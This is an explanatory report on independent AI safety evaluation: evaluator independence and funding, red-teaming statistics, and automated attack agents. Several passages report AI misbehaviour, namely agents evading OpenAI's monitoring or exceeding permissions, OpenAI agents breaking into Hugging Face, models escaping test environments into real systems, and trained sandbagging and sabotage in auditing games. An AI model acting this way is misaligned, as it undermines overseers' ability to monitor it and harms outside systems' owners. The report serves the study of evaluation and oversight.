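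Refusing fees removes only part of this pressure. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to models and free use of them. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR acknowledged that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR can afford to turn down fees because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. But donations can't buy access to an unreleased model if its developer refuses.

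Government evaluators don't need an AI company's money, but they may still depend on its cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The center was working under a voluntary agreement with OpenAI.

Evaluators need enough time with a model as well as information about it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release. NPR reports that it received four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall, so readers know to give less weight to a result that shows no problems.

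Control over publication is the most disputed of the five. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The effect of such a clause depends on how widely the developer defines "confidential", because the details most important for judging risk may also be trade secrets.

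Outside evaluators can also have personal ties to staff at AI companies. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, founder of a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

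### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They mainly wanted to know what share of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or evade the monitoring (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

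The researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and the monitors' instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers. An outsider who only sent prompts to a finished model could hardly have learned how much of OpenAI's internal activity was not monitored. Security was tight. CNA reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the visiting researchers on site, and that the visitors worked on company devices that never left the premises.

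METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including ways agents might have escaped monitoring or exceeded their permissions. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary ten weeks after the exercise ended. They had agreed to publish no more than that and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. The terms of the pilot did not allow them to say independently what kinds of redaction OpenAI had made, as they could with developers in some earlier evaluations.

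The exercise therefore worked well for telling OpenAI about its own weaknesses, but less well for informing anyone else. OpenAI had a good reason to keep some details secret, because a full public account might have helped an attacker or a misbehaving agent. That isn't a reason to hide the fact that details were removed. A sentence saying that OpenAI had removed three passages about unrepaired flaws would barely help an attacker, but it would warn readers that the summary was incomplete.

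OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood did not verify this. The exercise covered the monitoring system only as it stood on and before 21 July, although OpenAI was already expanding it. A reader in October could learn that the older system had serious gaps but had only OpenAI's word that they had been fixed. A short return visit to repeat the successful attacks would have provided better evidence.

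An earlier exercise at Anthropic had similar terms. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) gave Anthropic the resulting 26-page report but shared only a redacted version with some of its own staff. This protects the developer's secrets, but few of the tester's colleagues can check the work.

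#### Writing with the next developer in mind

METR and Redwood also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on a less complete record.

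OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. The investigators said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed and they stood by their findings. But they said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction.

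METR and Redwood's admission is unusually direct evidence that dependence on access can affect a report. Their concern was about access rather than money, and it was reasonable, since the public could end up knowing less if a harsh report led every developer to refuse access. The effect on the reader is still much the same as if they had softened the report to please a client. They deserve some credit for admitting this, since an evaluator with more to hide might not have.

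### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity.

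Anthropic's case for embedding evaluators starts from the fact that it can't publish everything that bears on the safety of its models. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some of this material could help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. An evaluator inside the company can examine it and publish reasoned conclusions without revealing it. Embedded staff can also follow a model through training, see how the company makes decisions and talk to employees. An outside team that receives a finished model a fortnight before its release can't do any of these things.

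Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now because, it says, there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and the work is too urgent to wait for one. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that Anthropic wants governments or a common pool to fund the work eventually, and that the agreement lets Accenture work with other developers and Anthropic appoint other evaluators.

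Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a harder problem. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. The two companies also planned to sell a product that puts Claude at the centre of large firms' software development. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for such work, it would damage a product that its parent company sells. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not mention this potential conflict.

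Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Having both partnerships makes Accenture less dependent on either developer. It also gives Accenture an interest in customers continuing to trust AI in general, and a frank report about either company could harm that trust.

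More than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on the day of the Accenture announcement, and the number later passed 200. They wanted embedded evaluators not to be owned or governed by the leading AI companies, to do no other significant business with them, and to receive no payment or reward that depends on the findings. They also called for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

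The Accenture arrangement fails that standard because Accenture has other business with Anthropic. The payment itself may be acceptable, because the signatories objected only to fees that depend on findings. Their rule would therefore allow the $2 million contract described above, even though the prospect of renewal could influence the evaluator. Anthropic's own criteria say that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it may meet those criteria, but it could still have a strong commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

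Anthropic's argument about urgency explains why it pays an evaluator, but not why it needed one that shares a sales business with it. Capacity may be a better explanation, since a large consulting firm can assign many more people than a small nonprofit. Accenture could reduce the conflict of interest by giving the people who sell Claude no control over Faculty's budget, promotions or decisions to publish.

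#### METR moves in

In October, Anthropic gave a second evaluator, METR, much better terms. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, though Anthropic can redact a few fixed categories of information, such as customer data. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can object in public without revealing the redacted text, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

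| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | By agreement with OpenAI | Anthropic chose it | Anthropic chose it |
| Payment | METR takes no fee for risk assessments | Anthropic pays | METR takes no fee for risk assessments |
| Access | Code, monitor settings, documents and interviews for three weeks | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled at the announcement | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
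| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Unsettled at the announcement | No approval needed, with limited redactions |
| Other interests | Future access and free use of models | Joint sales, training and product development | Future access and free use of models |

Anthropic places evaluators on three levels, and METR is the only one at the top, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR and evaluators on the middle level can publish without approval. Those on the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a working relationship with the company.

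A new evaluator may well misunderstand what it sees, so some review of its early reports is sensible. But an evaluator that has to get on well with the company before it is free to criticise has a reason to be agreeable at the start. Anthropic could instead correct factual errors and publish its objections beside the report, which would deal with mistakes without giving the company a veto.

### What changed auditors' reports in Gujarat

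The best experimental evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from pollution audits of factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many polluting plants to have a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of 473 plants, conducted with the state's environmental regulator.

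About half the plants kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers also repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was over. The plants they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

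Under Gujarat's old system, the inspected company chose and paid the auditor, which are the two features that worry critics of the Accenture arrangement. The trial shows that an audit industry built this way can produce mostly reassuring and often false reports, and that the same kind of auditors can do much better under different rules. The next table compares the trial's conditions with those AI evaluators worked under in autumn 2026.

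| Condition in the trial | Did AI evaluation meet it? |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No, developers chose or agreed to their evaluators |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Partly, since METR and government bodies took no fee from developers, but Accenture did |
| Repeat measurements by someone else | No, none of the arrangements above included routine checks on the evaluator |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No |
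| A regulator that received the reports and could act on them | Mostly not, since developers took part voluntarily |

METR meets part of the payment condition but not the other conditions. The trial can't show how much that helps on its own, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. An auditor with a secure fee might still be careless if nobody checked the readings. A developer that picks its evaluators could also choose one it expects to be lenient, even if a charity pays.

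Some of the package would be difficult to copy for AI. An engineer can check a pollution reading by returning to the chimney and measuring again, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Repeat checks would suit results with a clear answer, such as whether an attack gets past a safeguard. Random assignment needs enough interchangeable, qualified evaluators, and NPR's sources put the whole field at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

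A modest version is still possible, in which developers pay into a fund they don't control and the fund picks an evaluator at random from the three or four qualified for each subject. A second evaluator could then repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. The fund's managers would need legal or contractual power to make developers admit an evaluator they disliked, and that would probably be the hardest term to negotiate.

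### Voluntary promises and legal duties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Anthropic's arrangements with Accenture and METR could both satisfy it, although their terms are very different.

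The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. In the United States, California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 concerns mandatory audits of developers. A registry could help exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, and mandatory audits stop developers from avoiding review altogether. But Gujarat's plants already had to undergo audits, and most of the violations still went unreported. Lawmakers who want candid reports therefore also have to decide who picks the auditor, who pays and who checks the result.

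### Leaks, thin staffing and silent employees

Developers have reason to fear leaks. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a digital key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that works with several developers is still an attractive target, because a thief might find all their secrets in one place. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

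Some precautions against leaks would weaken the evaluation. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having the developer's employees observe embedded teams and stopping evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. An engineer may be less frank in an interview if a colleague from the company is watching. An evaluator limited to one developer would also have more to lose from a quarrel with it. Anthropic uses a narrower precaution with METR, whose embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

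Thin staffing is another weakness. The OpenAI pilot took about six weeks of one person's time. METR's six employees at Anthropic can do that much work every week if they work full time, but they have far more to examine. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with its internal documents.

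Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell points out that regulators send banks whole teams and rotate their staff. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A small team can still find problems, as the OpenAI pilot showed. But its findings can't support a general assurance that the company is safe, so it should list the areas it didn't examine.

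Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Either way, a developer that wants employees to be frank with evaluators needs written rules about what they may disclose. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks.

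### When the evaluator makes the mistake

Outside evaluators can also cause harm. A commentary in SC Media describes how errors in test environments supplied by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers, let models reach real computer systems in 2026. In OpenAI's case, the model was told it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. An invented target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that site while treating it as part of the exercise.

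Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems while working with outside test environments. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in a single test scenario, repaired it and notified those affected. The break-in at Hugging Face had a different cause, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI itself ran.

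If two developers hire the same evaluator, their reports may contain the same mistake. The reports can look like independent evidence when both depend on the same faulty equipment. An evaluator that discovers such an error also has a reason to keep it quiet, because it could lose customers by admitting it. A fixed fee or the right to publish would not remove that motive.

The SC Media commentary recommends that contracts require a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment and the network access the model actually had. An evaluator that later discovers a fault should have to tell every customer whose runs used the faulty setup, even if it found the fault while working for someone else. Customers could also demand a search of their past runs. These rules would make a known error traceable, but someone still has to find it, which in Gujarat was the job of the engineers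 who went back to the factories.

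## How can one tell whether a team has searched hard enough?

A red team that reports only three findings may have tested a safe system, or its members may have stopped trying, lacked the skill to find more, or searched in the wrong places. Three findings suggest that the system had about five faults if the team catches 60% of them, but about thirty if it catches 10%.

Software engineers have the same problem with code inspections. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review in which inspections found an average of only 57% of the faults in code and design documents. Some companies use past inspections to set upper and lower limits on the number of faults an inspection should find. They treat a count above the limits as a sign of a bad document and a count below them as a sign of a bad inspection. Briand, El-Emam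 and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, point out that a low count may also come from a good document, and that the limits tempt inspectors to find just enough faults to pass.

An organiser could ask the testers how much they think they missed. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' estimates of their own effectiveness had a median error of zero. But a median of zero means only that overestimates and underestimates balanced out, so any one team's estimate could still be badly wrong. AI testers may also understate what they missed because they want to sound thorough.

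Three other kinds of evidence can help to separate the explanations. The table gives the pattern one would expect in each case.

| Explanation for a short list | Known faults that the organiser planted | A second team working separately | The team's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | The team finds most of them | Finds little more | Many varied attempts in every area |
| The team was idle | The team misses most of them | Finds more | Few hours or attempts |
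| The team was unskilled | The team misses most of them | Finds more, if it has more skill | Many attempts, mostly crude or alike |
| The team was badly directed | The team finds only those in the areas it searched | Finds more, if its brief is different | Whole areas left blank |

### Why attack success rate doesn't measure the team

Red-teaming reports often give an attack success rate instead of a measure of how hard the team searched. That rate depends on the target and the wording of the brief as well as on the testers. A diligent team and a lazy one will both score close to zero against a very secure system.

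The rate also doesn't measure variety. Suppose one tester sends the same working jailbreak 1,000 times and gets a harmful reply 900 times. Another tries 1,000 different ideas, of which 50 work and expose 20 separate weaknesses. The first tester's success rate is 90% and the second's is 5%, although the second found 20 times as many weaknesses.

A reported success rate can mean different things depending on how many attempts each request gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* explains that many studies count a harmful request as a success if any one of several attempts gets an answer. By that measure, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of counting as a success if it is tried 392 times. In one published comparison, the researchers gave their own method 392 attempts per request and a rival method one, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%.

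Repeated attempts can account for a lot of apparent skill. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports a test in which 160 plain requests were each sent 50 times to an older Meta model, on a setting that made its answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model reached 88%, although that study used a different judge.

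Mistakes by the judge matter most when a system is well guarded. If *a* is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

(share of harmful replies caught × *a*) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − *a*)).

If a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a system that fails in 1% of attempts will seem to fail in about 6%. Most of the recorded successes will be harmless replies. A team could therefore raise its score without finding any real failures, by writing prompts that lead the judge to flag harmless replies.

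An organiser can compare two testers more fairly by giving them the same system, brief, judge and number of attempts, then counting the distinct faults that someone else has confirmed. The organiser will then know which tester found more faults, but not how many both missed.

### Planted faults

A planted fault is a known flaw that an organiser puts into a system to see whether testers find it. The idea came from an air defence system that kept radar operators alert in this way. Programmers took it up in the 1970s. It was originally proposed as a way to train, motivate and assess programmers, not to measure how many faults remained. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), on software security, describes planting faults as a way to learn how quickly testers find flaws.

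If an organiser plants 20 faults and the team finds 12, its detection rate is 60%. If the team also reports 9 real faults that were not planted, there were probably about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 of these, so about 6 remain undiscovered. Because 20 is a small sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 39% and 78%, which would put the total number of real faults between about 12 and 23.

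All of this assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. Recent experiments with AI show how much this assumption matters.

#### Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, one group tampers with some AI models and another tries to work out which ones, without knowing how they were trained. Marks and colleagues published an early example in 2025, which inspired the game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during tests. A group of three or four people prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the organisers let the group give them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

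An opposing team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the five models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train the models further. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. In a second round of 80 person-hours, they could also train the models on a few correct answers. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still got only two of the five right, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

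If the organisers had counted only planted faults, they would have credited the team with finding one of two in the first round and overlooked that it had flagged four of the five models as faulty. Organisers therefore need to measure the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate, because otherwise testers can improve their score by reporting everything.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game at Anthropic that had the opposite result. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and left two others harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and one human auditor then had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly. Only one saboteur stood out in the agent's reports and scores, and he caught the other two by reading the conversations with the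 most worrying scores.

In both games, the score depends on how well the faults were hidden and how good the auditors were. The saboteurs at Anthropic had no training in concealment and sometimes stated their purpose outright, whereas the most successful sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model. These results therefore don't show that one person with an automated agent is better than a team.

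#### Thirty-three planted flaws

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures, though its auditors checked records of research and did not attack a model. One researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then stood in for a dishonest AI system and produced 12 sabotaged versions containing 33 deliberate flaws. One of the smaller flaws was training a model on 10,000 examples instead of the 20,000 used in the honest version, which weakened the effect under study.

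Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, with 90 minutes for each. They could use AI assistants and rerun the experiments, and they had five guesses at what was wrong. Out of 155 chances to identify a flaw, they succeeded fully in 27 (17%) and partly in 14 (9%). They were also poor at telling whether a record contained sabotage. Across random pairs of one sabotaged and one honest record, they were more suspicious of the sabotaged one 59% of the time, which is close enough to 50% to be chance.

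Some flaws were much harder to find than others. Auditors fully identified only 14 of the 33 and missed another 16 entirely. If all the flaws had been equally hard to find, auditors with the same 17% success rate would have exposed about 19. In one sabotaged record, all five auditors at least partly identified the same serious flaw, but none noticed the other two serious ones. So finding a serious flaw doesn't show that a search was thorough.

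Relying on an average detection rate is risky for the same reason. If the real faults were more like the 16 that nobody noticed, an organiser who applied the 17% rate to them would underestimate how many remained.

#### Making planted faults realistic

The way an organiser creates a fault can make it easier to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes AI agents, not people, auditing 163 models with planted biases. The agents found a bias more often when the model stated it more often, with a correlation of 0.79. An organiser whose training method happened to make models state their biases often would overrate the auditors.

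Reopening real faults that the developer has repaired, in a test copy, is one way to get more realistic faults. Somebody has already found these faults, so they are probably easier to find than the ones nobody has found yet. Planting faults at several levels of difficulty and reporting a detection rate for each level would help.

People can also manipulate this measure. A manager who wants a quick release could plant obvious faults and boast about the detection rate. Testers could learn what planted faults usually look like and search for those instead of real dangers. It is therefore safer if someone outside the product team plants the faults and doesn't tell the testers how many there are.

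### Overlap between independent teams

Organisers can also estimate how many faults a search missed, without planting any, by having two teams test the same system separately and counting the faults that both found. Biologists use this method, known as capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the first team finds 24 faults, the second finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it seems to catch about half of all faults. Since it found 20, there should be about 40 in total. In symbols,

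N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40,

where n₁ and n₂ are the teams' findings and m is the number in common.

| | Second team found | Second team missed |
|---|---|---|
| First team found | 12 | 12 |
| First team missed | 8 | 8 (estimated) |

The teams have found 32 faults between them, so an estimated 8 remain that neither has found. The same calculation works within a single company if it leaves the first team's findings unrepaired until the second team has finished. Those faults then serve the same purpose as planted ones, without anyone having to invent them.

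The formula is unreliable for small numbers, and it fails if the teams have no findings in common, because it then divides by zero. Chapman's correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, avoids the division by zero and gives 39.4 in the example. El-Emam and Laitenberger compared several estimators in simulated inspections and found Chapman's best for two inspectors. Using it led to better decisions about whether to reinspect than the usual practice of never reinspecting. Even so, with 24 and 20 findings, the number of undiscovered faults could plausibly be anything from none to about 16.

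#### When the remainder looks too small

The method assumes that every fault is equally easy for a given team to find. Suppose a system has 60 faults, of which 20 are easy and 40 are hard. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each easy fault and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team will find 22 faults, and about 17 of those will be found by both. The formula will give a total of about 29 faults, which would leave only about 2 unfound, when about 33 actually remain.

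Shared methods have the same effect. If both teams work from the same public collection of jailbreaks, they will both easily find the faults those jailbreaks expose and struggle to find the rest. Swapping tips during the exercise also inflates the overlap, so the organiser should collect both lists before the teams compare notes.

Dividing the work causes the opposite error, because teams with separate areas will share few findings however thorough they are. If the two teams in the first example had only 2 faults in common, the formula would give a total of 240. An organiser who has divided up the system could have both teams search one area and apply the formula only to that area.

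Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on real inspections of software requirements. It usually underestimated the number of faults, and was rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and propose using experience to correct them.

Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife, which allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Its simplest version takes the number of distinct faults found and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one tester found, where *k* is the number of testers. If five testers find 30 faults, and only one tester found each of 15 of these, the estimate is 30 + 4/5 × 15 = 42. With only two teams, this version would still give an estimate of about 33 in the 60-fault example. It seems best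 to treat any of these estimates as a minimum.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a tool, based on capture-recapture, for managing crowd tests of ordinary software. There appears to be no published example of capture-recapture in AI red-teaming, where it would face two further problems. Developers may repair a model between one team's search and the next, so both teams need the same frozen version. Someone also has to decide when two jailbreaks expose the same fault, and a manager who wants to release the system has a reason to match them generously, because more matches lower the estimate of undiscovered faults. The estimate is very sensitive to this decision. In the first example, it would be 24 if a strict judge matched only 8 of the findings, but 2 if a generous judge matched 16.

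### Records of effort and coverage

A log of the team's work can show where nobody has looked, though not how many faults remain. Feffer and colleagues published a list of questions in 2024 that includes how much time, computing power, money and expert help an exercise used. In the six exercises they examined, organisers usually disclosed the cost of crowds but not of experts, so outsiders could not compare the two.

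The following log is invented, but it shows why the total number of findings isn't enough.

| Area | Hours | Attempts | Distinct faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50 | 900 | 7 |
| Dangerous chemistry | 45 | 300 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Harmful advice in languages other than English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team could truthfully report that it found eight faults and none in chemistry or in other languages, even though it spent 45 hours testing chemistry and never tested other languages. It also found faults faster in self-harm (one every five hours) than in fraud (one every seven). One fault is weak evidence, but self-harm and the untested languages seem more worth testing over the next week than fraud.

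Hours and attempts are poor measures of quality, so an organiser also needs to measure results. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates automated attackers by the number of distinct, confirmed faults they find per unit of time. It also measures how many kinds of threat the attackers cover, how severe the faults are, whether they recur, how much they differ from known attacks, and how many reports are false. A manager could use the same measures for people.

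In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a hypothetical developer scores each reply a tester obtains from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives, and plots each tester's results against time. A curve that stays flat for 100 hours suggests that the safeguards are strong, but an idle or unskilled tester would produce the same curve. The argument therefore relies on separate evidence that the testers were skilled, well equipped and motivated, and much of that evidence is about how the developer hired and paid them. Planting a few weaknesses for the testers to find would be a more direct check on their skill and effort.

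#### When new findings dry up

Many searches produce a lot of findings at first and fewer later. A team that finds 12 new faults in its first week, then 7, 3 and 1 in the next three weeks, may have found nearly everything or may have run out of ideas.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they predict how many new species they would find by repeating a period of trapping. They take the number of species seen exactly once, subtract the number seen twice, add the number seen three times, and so on. If testers working separately found 15 faults once, 6 twice, 3 three times and 1 four times, doubling the effort should reveal about 15 − 6 + 3 − 1 = 11 more. This would be a strong reason to continue. But the formula predicts only what more searching of the same kind would find, not how many faults a different method would reveal.

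More time may not help much if the method stays the same. Shenoy and colleagues asked their auditors for a judgement every 30 minutes. The auditors were more suspicious of the sabotaged record in 51% of pairs after 30 minutes and in 59% after 90 minutes, a rise small enough to be chance.

Logs are also easy to manipulate. Testers can work slowly to add hours, run a script to add attempts, or send a single prompt in each area so that none looks untested. They can hold back a few early findings and report them gradually, so the search looks productive for longer. If the rule is to stop after two days without a new finding, a tired team can end the exercise by reporting nothing new for two days. An organiser could instead have a skilled newcomer test the system for several days without seeing the team's notes, and let the team stop only if the newcomer finds nothing serious that the team had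 missed.

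## What is left for human testers when AI systems do much of the attacking?

By late 2026, AI agents were writing and running many of the attacks in safety evaluations. People still chose what to test, wrote the instructions, judged unclear outputs and took responsibility for the report. At Anthropic, for example, researchers think of situations where an AI agent could do harm and write them up as simulations. Petri, an automated auditing tool, then tests the model in them, and the researchers continue by hand. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and the UK AI Security Institute has also used the tool. Sharing scenarios saves work, but organisations that start from the same set may overlook the same dangers.

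People's choices also affect the automated testing. Feffer and colleagues found that the wording of instructions changed how often AI attackers succeeded. Their review also found that organisers frequently tell human testers what they must not do, but often tell agents that no ethical limits apply. An organiser who tells an agent this has to restrain it in some other way, such as controlling which systems it can reach.

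Developers still recruit human attackers. Business Standard reports that Google DeepMind uses specialist red teams alongside its automated tests. The developer Reflection tested its Beam model with an automated attacker and in a public contest that Gray Swan has run repeatedly since late 2025, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection also co-sponsored a three-week bounty with other developers. Companies would probably not keep paying for these events if they thought automated attacks found everything, though sponsorship also brings publicity.

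### One operator and 674 attacks

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, making 7,727 attempts in all. A single operator typed 68 goals in ordinary language, such as getting the model to write ransomware, and reviewed the results without writing any code. The agent chose from three methods of attack and disguised some requests, for instance by translating them or presenting them as role-play.

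The paper's reported success rate of 85% looks too high. It lists 401 attacks that drew a full answer, 20 that drew a partial one and 253 that were refused, which gives a success rate of about 62%. Adding 152 findings of low severity brings the figure to 85%, but the totals suggest that these were refusals. The same AI model also wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can exaggerate severity, and their tool lets the operator overrule a verdict.

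All three authors work at Dreadnode, the company that makes the tool. They did not have experts do the same job by hand, so the claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours has no measured human baseline. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, and that success against it is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The scope was also narrow, and Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment would take days.

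Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people were still better at long chains of reasoning, deceptions that depend on context and new kinds of attack. He also said some well-guarded models refuse to plan attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm or weapons of mass destruction. A team that can't find a model that will plan these attacks would have to write them itself, so automation may leave people with some of the most disturbing work.

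The agent also produces a lot for people to review. At three minutes each, reviewing the run's 573 findings would take almost 29 hours, nearly ten times as long as the attacks took.

### Ten professionals against AI agents

The most detailed comparison of human and AI attackers comes from computer security. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours attacking a university network of about 8,000 machines. Several AI agents attacked the same network. They included two versions of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, in which a supervising model gives tasks to other models. Lin and colleagues counted only what ARTEMIS found in its first ten hours.

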